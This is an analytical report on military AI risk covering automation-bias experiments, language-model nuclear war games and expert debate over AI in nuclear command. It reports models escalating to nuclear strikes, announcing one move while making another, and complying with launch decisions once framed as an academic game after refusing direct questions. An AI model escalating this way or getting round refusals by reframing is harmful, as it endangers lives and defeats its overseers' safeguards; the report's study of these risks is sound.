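The estimated chance that people would change an answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent among those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a little more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The estimate for those with the most background is less certain because few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both of the survey's factual questions correctly.

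Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice could be right. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to accept help. The survey is therefore better evidence of who relies on AI than of how often that reliance does harm.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured the harm more directly in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a picture guide.

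| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the most useful for judging a decision-support system, because the row above it apparently includes rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. Cadets followed roughly one wrong recommendation in 12, and civilians more than one in six. The estimates in the last row account for differences in practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, so the cadets' greater skill does not seem to explain the whole gap.

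Kahn and colleagues think military education may have helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a language model, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets may also have been more motivated, since identifying aircraft is closer to their future work.

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers said that the adviser had been extensively tested, although this description had no connection with whether its advice was right. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-judged trust, which it usually would be. But officers could also trust warning software too much because it had passed every test, even if it had never faced a real crisis. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate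 aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. Missile-warning software would probably be right nearly all the time, which could make its rare errors harder to catch.

Both groups also appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds. This would be a more serious problem than automation bias, but the figure is hard to interpret. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, participants would have had to reject about nine in ten of its correct recommendations. The count probably includes people who had no reason to change their answer because it was already right.

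Kahn and colleagues tested cadets, and serving officers may respond differently. Surveys by Lushenko and Sparrow, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that some military groups trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how forces should use it. Those surveys measured attitudes, so they can't show how often an officer would follow a wrong recommendation. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population, and recommend repeating it with older officers and other services.

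The experiment tested whether people would act on bad advice, but it did not test another kind of automation bias, which is failing to act because a machine gave no warning. Officials described that error after the school strike in Minab.

No lives depended on whether participants identified an aircraft correctly. Horowitz and Kahn discuss earlier research suggesting that people become more wary of algorithms as the stakes rise, so officers might question a nuclear warning more carefully than an aircraft identification. But they would also have less time and information, which could make them more dependent on the machine. The cadets' 8 per cent is therefore evidence that trained people make this mistake, but not an estimate of how often officers in a command centre would make it.

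### The first war games with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, reports an early test of how language models behave in international crises. The researchers created eight imaginary countries and let copies of one model control all of them. On each turn, every country chose among actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and the researchers scored the choices by severity. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

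No people played that game, so it could not show whether people would have been more restrained. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared national security experts with language models in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises that study as showing that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. But Lamparth and colleagues reported that the results depended on the model, and that a model's aggressiveness also changed with its instructions. They sometimes asked a model to write out a discussion among the players, and sometimes asked it only for the team's decisions. The written discussions contained little real exchange between the players, and the models could not reproduce the effects of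 players' backgrounds and preferences. A commander who asked one model to play several advisers might therefore get very little disagreement among them.

Changing a model's instructions can also make it more restrained. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to an earlier war game and reported much less escalation. This is encouraging for an armed force that tests its instructions carefully, but it also means that two headquarters could get different advice from the same model because their staff had set it up differently.

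The results of the 2024 studies are now mainly of historical interest, because much more capable models have replaced the ones tested. Newer models reason at length about an opponent's beliefs and intentions, but this has not made them reliably cautious.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published his simulations in February 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and fear of a nuclear first strike.

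Each turn had the same steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do.
4. The simulation revealed both actions together and adjusted the balance of territory.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They received descriptions of the actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act. Only the side whose action was replaced received notice of the change, though that side could reveal it in a public statement.

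Payne reports that 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent) reached tactical nuclear use. Models probably fired a nuclear weapon in fewer games than that, because his count includes every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of these actions are threats to destroy cities. He mentions three occasions on which a state made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. The true share is therefore probably between 80 and 95 per cent.

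The 95 per cent figure also depends on counting games instead of decisions, since a single choice at this level by either side was enough to include a game. Payne's appendix implies that such choices made up no more than about 11 per cent of the roughly 650 decisions in the tournament.

The table shows the highest levels that each model reached in its 14 games.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat to cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
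|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, both through simulated accidents |

When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but once the crisis became nuclear, it often went further. It threatened cities in most of its games but never chose to destroy them. Gemini was the least predictable. It chose all-out war on the fourth turn of a game in which it was told that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack.

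Of the three models, GPT-5.2 changed most depending on whether a game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in only one of six games, and it lost every such game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. It justified a nuclear strike on the last turn of one game by writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". An evaluator who had seen only the games without deadlines might have considered GPT-5.2 the safest of the three.

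The opponent also affected how models behaved. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in the alliance scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini quickly escalated to threatening cities. A test that pairs a model only with itself could therefore miss how it behaves against a more aggressive opponent.

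None of the models ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

For decision support, the models' predictions may matter more than their choices, because a leader could ask for a forecast without asking what to do. Depending on the model, between 51 and 66 per cent of forecasts were close to what the opponent did, but 6 to 11 per cent greatly underestimated the opponent. Before one defeat, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike, yet it predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make another threat. In such games, GPT-5.2 chose either its final nuclear warning or an expanded nuclear campaign, and a simulated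 accident turned that choice into all-out war. Forecasts based on past behaviour can look reliable until the opponent has a reason to behave differently, which is when a leader most needs them.

### How much did the rules cause the escalation?

Payne's rules gave the models good reasons to escalate. The state that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count dead civilians, radioactive fallout or the anger of other governments. If both states chose all-out war on the same turn, the game ended in mutual destruction, but a state that chose it alone could win.

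A concession would normally have lost territory, so the models' lack of concessions is partly a sensible response to the scoring. They had access to how earlier turns had changed the balance, though not to the formula itself.

Some of the instructions went further. In the first-strike scenario, the models read that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini's only deliberate choice of all-out war came in this scenario, so it was following the logic of its briefing. In another, the models read that defeat would destroy their country's independence and that they had to consider "all options". These two scenarios and two others had deadlines. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. The stakes may therefore have contributed as much as the time limit to GPT-5.2's change of behaviour.

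Simulated accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and the other side could not reliably tell them from deliberate escalation. These accidents may have pushed some games over the nuclear threshold. Payne also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about every pattern. He expected newer models to replace the three he tested, and they since have.

The rules don't fully explain the results, however, because the three models behaved very differently even though they had the same options and scoring and each played both states. Real leaders, like the models in these games, may face deadlines and briefings that warn of an imminent attack. If a worried staff officer gave a model such a briefing, its advice could be just as extreme. Payne's games are good evidence that the briefing and the choice of model can greatly affect the recommendation, but weak evidence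 of how often models would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis.

Since Payne's study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has extended testing to decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether a model's choice depends on the language of the prompt. In its experiment, nine models played a game about two imaginary countries competing for a resource, with the earlier moves fixed so that only the language differed.

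While designing this game, the researchers found that several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A refusal is a poor safeguard, because a user can get round it by rewording the question. But a model that launches in a game might behave differently if it had reason to think the war was real. The rules again made a launch attractive, because only one country had nuclear weapons and using them won the game.

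In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay reports less extreme escalation with a different design. He gave a model material on military doctrine, historical cases and war games, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint before each decision. He then ran hundreds of simulations of possible wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. States tended to start using nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war in one region, before their survival was in danger. The strikes were usually limited, and most wars ended in a stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

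Keay's results are more reassuring about all-out nuclear war than about the first use of a nuclear weapon. Payne's models also rarely reached all-out war, so the two sets of results differ less than they first appear to. Keay does not name the models or say how many simulations ended in each way, so it is hard to judge how often escalation stayed limited. He notes that tabletop exercises with people pointed to the same threshold for nuclear use, but this agreement is weaker evidence because he had already given lessons from war games to the model.

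### How people escalate in war games

Payne's study had no human players, so it can't show that people would have been more restrained under the same rules. Many people use nuclear weapons freely in computer games that reward them for it. A fair comparison would give experienced officials the same briefings, menu and scoring as the models. Of the studies described here, *Human vs. Machine* comes closest. Its models were older, and it ended after two moves, so it could not show how a long crisis develops.

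Older war games suggest that experienced people are usually, but not always, reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied American games from the Cold War and found that senior players generally avoided nuclear use. In 1983, however, the Pentagon's Proud Prophet game ended in a huge nuclear exchange after players tried limited strikes. In the more recent games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, up to 21 per cent of the groups with a cyber advantage launched a nuclear attack in one scenario.

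That rate is much lower than Payne's 95 per cent, but Schneider and colleagues counted the decisions of individual groups, while Payne counted a game if either side crossed the threshold at any time. Human players may also hold back because colleagues are watching or because they expect to discuss their decisions afterwards, though they too know that nobody will die.

Real crises test human restraint better than experiments do, and no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, but he also notes that the historical record is short and includes some luck. Current models seem likely to suggest nuclear use more readily than most officials would, at least when their instructions stress winning. The size of the difference is unknown.

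### What this means for decision support

In Payne's games, the model's choice took effect immediately. Bad advice does harm only if someone accepts it:

harmful decisions = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that people follow

Suppose a targeting program makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. If analysts followed wrong advice as often as the cadets did, about four of those errors would lead to wrongful strikes. At the civilians' rate, about nine would. Training could therefore prevent roughly half the wrongful strikes in this example without any change to the software. Commanders could also investigate the first wrongful strikes and stop using the program, but that would be too late for the people already killed, and militaries have a poor record of making such corrections.

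The cadets' one-in-12 rate of following wrong recommendations comes from aircraft identification, so it is not a reliable estimate for a president considering nuclear war. A president would have far stronger reasons to refuse, and could consult other people if there was time. Still, an error rate that an air force could discover and reduce over hundreds of strikes might be unacceptable for a nuclear decision, which might involve only one important recommendation and could not be reversed.

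A model's advice could lead to nuclear war even if it never recommended a nuclear launch. The model could wrongly predict that an opponent was bluffing, as some models did in Payne's games, or leave a concession off a list of options. A leader might then order a conventional attack that provoked a nuclear response. Since the models in Payne's games never chose a concession, staff should explicitly ask the model to include concessions among its options and have people prepare some options without its help.

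Training has to teach people when a particular system is likely to be wrong. A general warning about automation bias can't do that, and greater suspicion of AI would not solve the problem either. An officer who distrusted missile-warning software might report an attack even if the software had correctly identified a flash as sunlight.

Armed forces could learn more by testing people and models together. They could give officers a realistic crisis, secretly include some wrong recommendations and omit some warnings, and compare the officers' decisions with those of teams that had no AI. They could check the results for conventional targeting against real strikes, but for nuclear decisions they would have only the exercises, whose participants would know that no missiles would be launched.

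## Which do experts consider the greater risk, and why?

Many experts regard nuclear command as the most dangerous place for military AI, because a mistake there could start a nuclear war. Others think such a war is more likely to begin with poor analysis, bad advice or a conventional conflict that AI has made faster. These views are compatible, since the first is mainly about severity and the second about likelihood. Some experts also think AI could make nuclear forces safer if governments limited it to suitable tasks. Most of the writers below accept parts of all these arguments but disagree about which danger deserves the most attention.

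### Why nuclear command might be the worst place for AI

The clearest ranking comes from Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, a report by the Global Challenges Foundation. Garcia, who sits on an international commission on military AI, calls the use of AI in nuclear command and control the gravest risk. She expects it to make false alarms more likely, give hackers new ways into command systems and weaken states' confidence in their second-strike capability. She also calls it the most serious "long-term" risk, so she may consider other dangers more pressing now.

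Chaudhry and Klein (2023) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* for the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce extreme risks from new technology. They explain that a mistake could get through for the reasons familiar from missile warning: scarce data, opaque software, automation bias and too little time for checks. They want the United States to prohibit AI in the highest-risk military decisions, or at least restrict it very tightly.

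They also warn of "artificial escalation", in which each of two hostile states uses software that reacts to moves the other's software recommended. One state's software might recommend dispersing missiles, and the other's might treat the dispersal as preparation for an attack. Leaders on each side would have a reason to defer to their own software if they believed the enemy was already acting at machine speed.

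The case for ranking nuclear command as the greater risk is stronger if it rests on irreversibility, though Garcia does not make this argument. Commanders can stop using a faulty targeting program after the first wrongful strikes, but nuclear retaliation might destroy the institutions that would have learned from the mistake.

Dan Smith, SIPRI's director in 2025, is often quoted in support of this view. Mukherjee (2025), writing for NewsX, reports his warning of "true doomsday scenarios" if states ever fully handed the launch decision to AI. No government has announced such a step, so we cannot infer from his warning how he would compare AI in missile warning with AI in conventional forces. DW reports that he also warned of a new nuclear arms race, riskier than the Cold War one largely because of AI and other new technology.

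The main objection is that severity alone can't determine which risk is greater. In 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. He considers automated launch among the gravest risks, but also among the best understood and the easiest to prohibit.

Chaudhry and Klein could reply that their scenario needs only warning software that people trust too much, not automated launch. Governments have been much less willing to rule out such software than automated launch. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks human control of the launch decision is enough, but it doesn't show that such software is more likely to cause a nuclear war than AI in conventional forces, and these writers don't claim that it is. Chaudhry and Klein want a law requiring meaningful human control over every potentially lethal military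 decision, because nuclear escalation can begin in a conventional conflict. Garcia fears that conventional wars could become too fast for people to control.

### Why fear of a machine launch might be a distraction

In the Vox article *When it comes to nukes and AI, people are worried about the wrong thing*, Keating (2025) argues that the real danger is a person who relies on AI when deciding whether to launch. He estimates that an American president might have two or three minutes to decide after being briefed on an attack. A president in that position could keep full authority over the weapons and still start a war because of unreliable information.

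AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) goes further and argues that no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI, now or later. The argument is mostly political. Leaders rarely lack confidence in their own judgement, and an elected leader who proposed letting a machine make that decision would probably lose office. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. Armed forces also have little need for AI in nuclear targeting, since most nuclear targets are large and planners choose them in advance. They need it far more to find moving targets, as in Iran, where American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks.

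The evidence for this varies in strength. According to AI Frontiers, a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects published by the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. That suggests most of the money is going elsewhere, but a military would probably not advertise its most secret nuclear projects. AI Frontiers also cites a finding that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time. Public opinion may restrain a president, but it is a poor guide to how an officer would treat a program that had been right for years.

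The Soviet Union is a more useful test because its leaders had strong reasons to automate retaliation. Geist and Lohn (2018) report in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that the Soviet Union considered a system that would launch missiles automatically if it lost contact with the leadership. Soviet officials apparently rejected that system in favour of Perimeter, which still left the final step to people.

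AI Frontiers sees three more realistic ways for AI to make war likelier:

- Arms racing could make states feel less secure. Germany was willing to fight Britain in 1914 with far fewer battleships, and China deters the United States with about 16 per cent as many warheads. Leaders might not accept such a gap in AI, because they believe the winner could gain a permanent lead.
- Miscalculation could result from deception or from misplaced confidence. American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online. Before the First World War, governments wrongly believed that new technology favoured the attacker, and many people now believe the same about AI.
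- Faster weapons could leave less time to decide. The article's main example is the hypersonic glider, which can steer around sensors and might leave leaders less than ten minutes.

Hypersonic gliders are the weakest example, at least as an argument about AI. A glider shortens radar warning mainly because of how it flies, and satellites can still detect its launch. The danger of a permanent lead is also easy to exaggerate. A country that trails in AI can still deter an attack if its nuclear weapons would survive one, so the gap matters most if AI helps an enemy find those weapons. Miscalculation seems the most plausible of the three because it only requires leaders to believe something false at a bad moment.

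Shanahan worries about software that was never meant for nuclear use. Analysts might use a language model to summarise reports on a conventional crisis, and the summary might later shape a president's options without the president knowing. An error could also pass from one program to another and become harder to trace at each step. He wants American national security leaders to require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would take little effort and would let a leader ask for a second opinion, although disclosure wouldn't reveal whether the summary was wrong.

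Ruhl (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, also belongs partly in this group. He argues that public debate about autonomous weapons concentrates on humanitarian harm and a possible ban, and neglects the risk of great-power or nuclear war. He would rather donors pay for research on that risk and for confidence-building measures between the states most likely to deploy such weapons. But he is comparing two dangers of conventional military AI, so his argument doesn't imply that AI in NC3 is the lesser risk. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, similarly finds that governments have not thoroughly examined how interactions between nuclear and non-nuclear forces could lead to nuclear use.

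Critics can object that this argument relies too much on leaders' reluctance to give up control. Long's paper for the Federation of American Scientists describes a possible exception, a ruler who trusts neither his generals nor a successor. Leaders who keep the final decision can also lose the ability to make it well.

Keating and Shanahan have a ready answer to the second point because it is their own main concern, but AI Frontiers does not. The article considers a leader consulting AI about a nuclear strike almost as unlikely as one handing over the decision, and argues that leaders would not blindly follow advice against their own judgement. Keating's position is stronger, because advice can shape a leader's judgement as it forms. If a program wrongly reports that an enemy is preparing to fire, the president may order a strike and still feel that the decision was entirely independent.

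### Why some experts want AI in nuclear forces

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who helps the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock, thinks the debate pays too little attention to useful applications of AI. In an article also called *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) gives six conditions that make an application less risky. The conditions can't be added up into a score, but the more of them an application meets, the more sensible he considers it.

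Lin wrote the conditions for nuclear forces, but they can also be applied to conventional ones. The table applies them to one conventional use and two nuclear ones. Maintenance is Lin's example of a low-stakes use, and most of the other entries are illustrative judgements.

| Lin's condition | Predicting when parts will fail | Missile warning | Choosing conventional targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | No | No |
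| Companies already do something similar | Yes | Only in part | Only in part |
| People have time to check the output | Yes | Minutes at most | Yes for planned targets, often not for moving ones |
| Staff can compare the output with known facts | Yes | For launches, but not for the intention to attack | Often, if someone investigates |
| The force can work without the AI | Yes | If it keeps the older system | If it keeps enough analysts |
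| Something can limit the damage | Inspections | Other sensors and officers, but only before a launch | Commanders can stop later strikes |

Maintenance meets all six conditions. Missile warning and conventional targeting both fail the condition about harm, so conventional uses of AI are not necessarily safe. Targeting does better than missile warning mainly because investigators can check past strikes and commanders can stop future ones, but these advantages exist only if the armed force investigates its strikes.

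Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control. The United States continuously screens people who work with nuclear weapons for problems such as debt, drug misuse or security violations. Software could search the large volume of records and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help guards confirm someone's identity from patterns such as the way they walk. A wrong flag might damage someone's career, but it would not bring a weapon closer to being fired.

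Long supports a more ambitious use. He thinks the risk of a false alarm from AI is probably modest compared with the risk from the existing, partly automated warning system. He gives no figures, and the comparison depends heavily on whether the new software leaves the sensors independent of one another. Lin is more cautious. He argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the American false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic training tape would contain everything such software would treat as evidence of an attack. This is true if the AI received the same false data as the computers, but an AI connected directly to the satellites and radars would have detected no missiles.

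Military officials such as Gen. Cotton tend to present speed as the main benefit of AI, but participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable warned about speed more consistently than about anything else.

The main objection to limited use is that limits may not last and that a new system is most dangerous when people understand it least. Participants in the workshops that Geist and Lohn describe agreed that the riskiest period comes just after AI acquires a new ability, such as advising on escalation. Supporters can reply that governments should introduce such tools in peacetime and wait until their weaknesses are well known, but Scharre's doubts about peacetime experience apply here. The participants expected AI eventually to make fewer errors than people in these tasks. However, better predictions could tempt a state to take more risks, because it might think it knew exactly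 how far it could push an opponent.

The supporters' case is therefore strongest for maintenance and personnel checks, weaker for missile warning and weakest for advice to leaders.

### What groups of experts have concluded

RAND, an American research institute, held three workshops in May and June 2017 on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040, and published Geist and Lohn's account of them in 2018. Sixteen people attended the first, many of them RAND researchers. The second had 19, including well-known AI researchers and nuclear-weapon experts from national laboratories. The third had 15, including officials from the US Army, the Pentagon and the State Department.

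Participants generally agreed that advanced AI could seriously weaken nuclear stability, but they disagreed about how. Geist and Lohn sorted their opinions into three groups:

- "Complacents" thought the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance were too hard for AI.
- "Alarmists" thought AI could make nuclear forces vulnerable, or could frighten an opponent even if it barely worked. Some would never trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision.
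- "Subversionists" expected enemies to deceive the software. This might protect hidden missiles from an AI that was searching for them, but it might also let an attacker fool an AI that was watching for a first strike.

Technical expertise did not always make people more worried. At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that AI could find and track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a leading specialist in deceiving neural networks, disagreed because it thought states could fool the software. Younger participants seemed more comfortable with AI advisers than older ones.

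The workshops covered both main parts of the comparison, the search for an enemy's launchers and advice on nuclear use, but Geist and Lohn do not report a vote on which one participants considered more dangerous. The participants were not a representative sample. Geist and Lohn thought that those from the AI field cared more about safety than most of their colleagues, so the workshops may have underrepresented the Complacents. The discussions took place before modern language models existed, and are now mainly useful for showing how early these disagreements appeared.

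The 2026 roundtable reached no single conclusion on whether AI would make nuclear forces safer or more dangerous. Participants objected to dividing the debate into people for and against AI, and preferred to judge each use separately. The Future of Life Institute, which published Chaudhry and Klein's warning, funded and helped organise the event. This may have influenced the agenda, but speakers such as Long still argued that several uses carried little risk.

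SIPRI held a workshop in Stockholm on 22 and 23 September 2025 with diplomats and experts on nuclear weapons, military AI and arms control. The participants included people from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, which makes this the most international of the three efforts. They worked through three scenarios and discussed whether military AI creates new escalation risks or worsens old ones. SIPRI's announcement included no conclusions, so it can't be used as evidence for either side.

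None of these groups reported asking its members whether AI poses a greater risk in NC3 or in conventional forces. Such a survey may exist, but none of the experts discussed here cites one. A useful survey would have to define NC3 and ask about likelihood and severity separately, because otherwise two people who agree about every actual system could give opposite answers.

### Will the pledges hold?

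According to AI Frontiers, the promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launch will hold because it matches what leaders want anyway. On this view, Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would ever have considered giving up the decision. This is probably right for most leaders in most circumstances, but it also means the pledge changed very little.

Shanahan is less confident and expects states to become more likely to put AI directly into nuclear command if they have no agreed limits. He also points out that an early draft of the State Department's political declaration on military AI included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons. The United States had made the same commitment elsewhere, so the omission did not change its policy, but more than 50 states later endorsed the declaration without that commitment.

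Lin doubts that agreements could do much even if states signed them, because nobody could reliably verify compliance. He therefore advises each country to focus on restraining itself. Long calls agreement on human decision-making the "lowest-hanging fruit" and expects warning, planning and other uses of AI to require much more detailed rules. A pledge is most likely to fail where a leader fears being killed in a first strike, and where breaking it would be hard to detect.

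### Do warning and advice count as nuclear command?

The official American definition of nuclear command includes situation monitoring and decision-making among its five functions, so a president who relied on bad advice from AI would be an example of AI failing in nuclear command. Keating presents this danger as an alternative to the usual fear about AI and nuclear weapons, but Chaudhry and Klein would count it among their own concerns. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two sides comes from not specifying which system they mean.

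The same confusion affects claims about whether NC3 already uses AI. Participants in the 2026 roundtable assumed that some NC3 components did. Five months earlier, Shanahan had seen no evidence that any state even intended to integrate AI directly. They may be using different definitions, since software that sorts satellite images for planners can count as part of the nuclear system or as an ordinary intelligence tool.

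*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this trouble by assessing NC3, threats to second-strike forces and AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons separately. According to SIPRI's accompanying summary, states generally agree on human control of nuclear decisions but not on what it means. The definition matters in practice because a ban on "AI in NC3" that covered only the launch decision would prohibit a use of AI that almost nobody plans, while one that covered all five functions would also prohibit software that predicts radio failures.

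### Would a conventional failure lead to nuclear use?

Lin writes that nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional conflict than to begin without one. He gives the example of entangled satellites, which serve both the enemy's conventional and nuclear forces. An AI with authority to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites might hit some of these, even if neither side had put AI into nuclear command.

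Conventional AI failures could still be unlikely to cause nuclear war, even if most nuclear wars would begin that way. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten nuclear wars would start as conventional wars, but only one in 10,000 serious failures of conventional AI would lead to nuclear use. Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers have likewise not led to nuclear use, though they are weaker evidence about a war between two nuclear powers.

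A conventional conflict could escalate to nuclear war partly because of a failure in nuclear command. A government might wrongly conclude from its targeting software that its opponent was preparing a first strike, and its officers might then believe a false alarm from the warning system. Correcting either error could have prevented the war, so experts who blamed conventional AI and those who blamed AI in NC3 would both be partly right.

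## Can the two risks be compared in numbers?

Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, so any calculation of which is greater depends partly on guesses. It can still show which guesses matter. Unless AI is extremely unlikely to cause a nuclear war, mistaken killings by AI in conventional systems add little to the total number of expected deaths. The result then depends mostly on whether AI is more likely to cause a nuclear war through nuclear command or through conventional forces, and on how many people a war started in each way would kill.

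### A simple model

For AI in nuclear command, the expected number of extra deaths in a year is

NC3 risk = p₁ × D₁

where p₁ is the yearly probability that AI in NC3 causes a nuclear war and D₁ is the number of people that war would kill. AI in conventional forces can kill in two ways, so its risk has two parts:

conventional risk = p₂ × D₂ + E

Here p₂ is the yearly probability that conventional AI leads to a nuclear war, D₂ is the number of deaths in that war, and E is the number of deaths each year from conventional AI's own errors. Because p₁, p₂ and E are marginal risks, each is negative if AI prevents more harm than it causes.

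Suppose, for illustration, that errors in conventional systems directly kill 1,000 people a year and that a nuclear war would kill a billion. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of the war would also mean 1,000 expected deaths a year, making that the break-even probability. If the war involved only one weapon and killed 100,000 people, the break-even probability would be one in a hundred. The table gives the break-even probability for other death tolls, and for a world in which conventional errors kill ten times as many people.

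| Deaths in the nuclear war | Yearly chance of war that equals 1,000 direct deaths | Yearly chance of war that equals 10,000 direct deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 billion | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 500,000 |

If the yearly chance of a billion-death war is well above one in a million, direct deaths from conventional errors hardly affect the comparison. For instance, if AI has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing such a war through each path, each path accounts for 10,000 expected deaths a year and conventional errors add 1,000. Doubling either probability would change the result far more than doubling the number of wrongful strikes.

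If a war required failures in both systems, removing AI from either would prevent it, so the war's deaths belong in both formulas. Adding the two risks to get the total danger from military AI would count those deaths twice.

### How many people would a nuclear war kill?

The atomic bombs of 1945 killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki, according to Maas and colleagues. Most deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mainly because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. In their smallest scenario for a war between India and Pakistan, in which the two sides use 100 weapons, about 27 million people die in the attacks and about 255 million from famine.

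The famine estimates assume that countries stop trading food, and they depend heavily on how much soot rises high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a similar regional war and found that little soot would rise that high, so the effect on the world's climate would be small. If they are right, the death toll of the smaller war would be closer to 27 million than to 280 million. A nuclear war could therefore kill anywhere from about 100,000 people to about five billion.

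### Would both paths lead to the same kind of war?

A false alarm might lead to a larger war than a battlefield crisis would. Under a launch-on-warning posture, a president who believes hundreds of missiles are coming has a reason to fire many land-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them. A government losing a conventional war might instead fire one nuclear weapon to frighten its opponent into stopping.

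The limited war could still grow. Suppose that a single weapon kills 100,000 people, but that there is a chance g that the exchange grows into a war that kills a billion. The average death toll is then

D₂ = (1 − g) × 100,000 + g × 1,000,000,000

If g is 10 per cent, the average is about 100 million deaths, so the conventional path would have to be ten times as likely as a billion-death false alarm to do the same expected harm. If g is 1 per cent, the average is about 10 million, and the conventional path would have to be about 100 times as likely. Almost all of these expected deaths come from the chance of growth.

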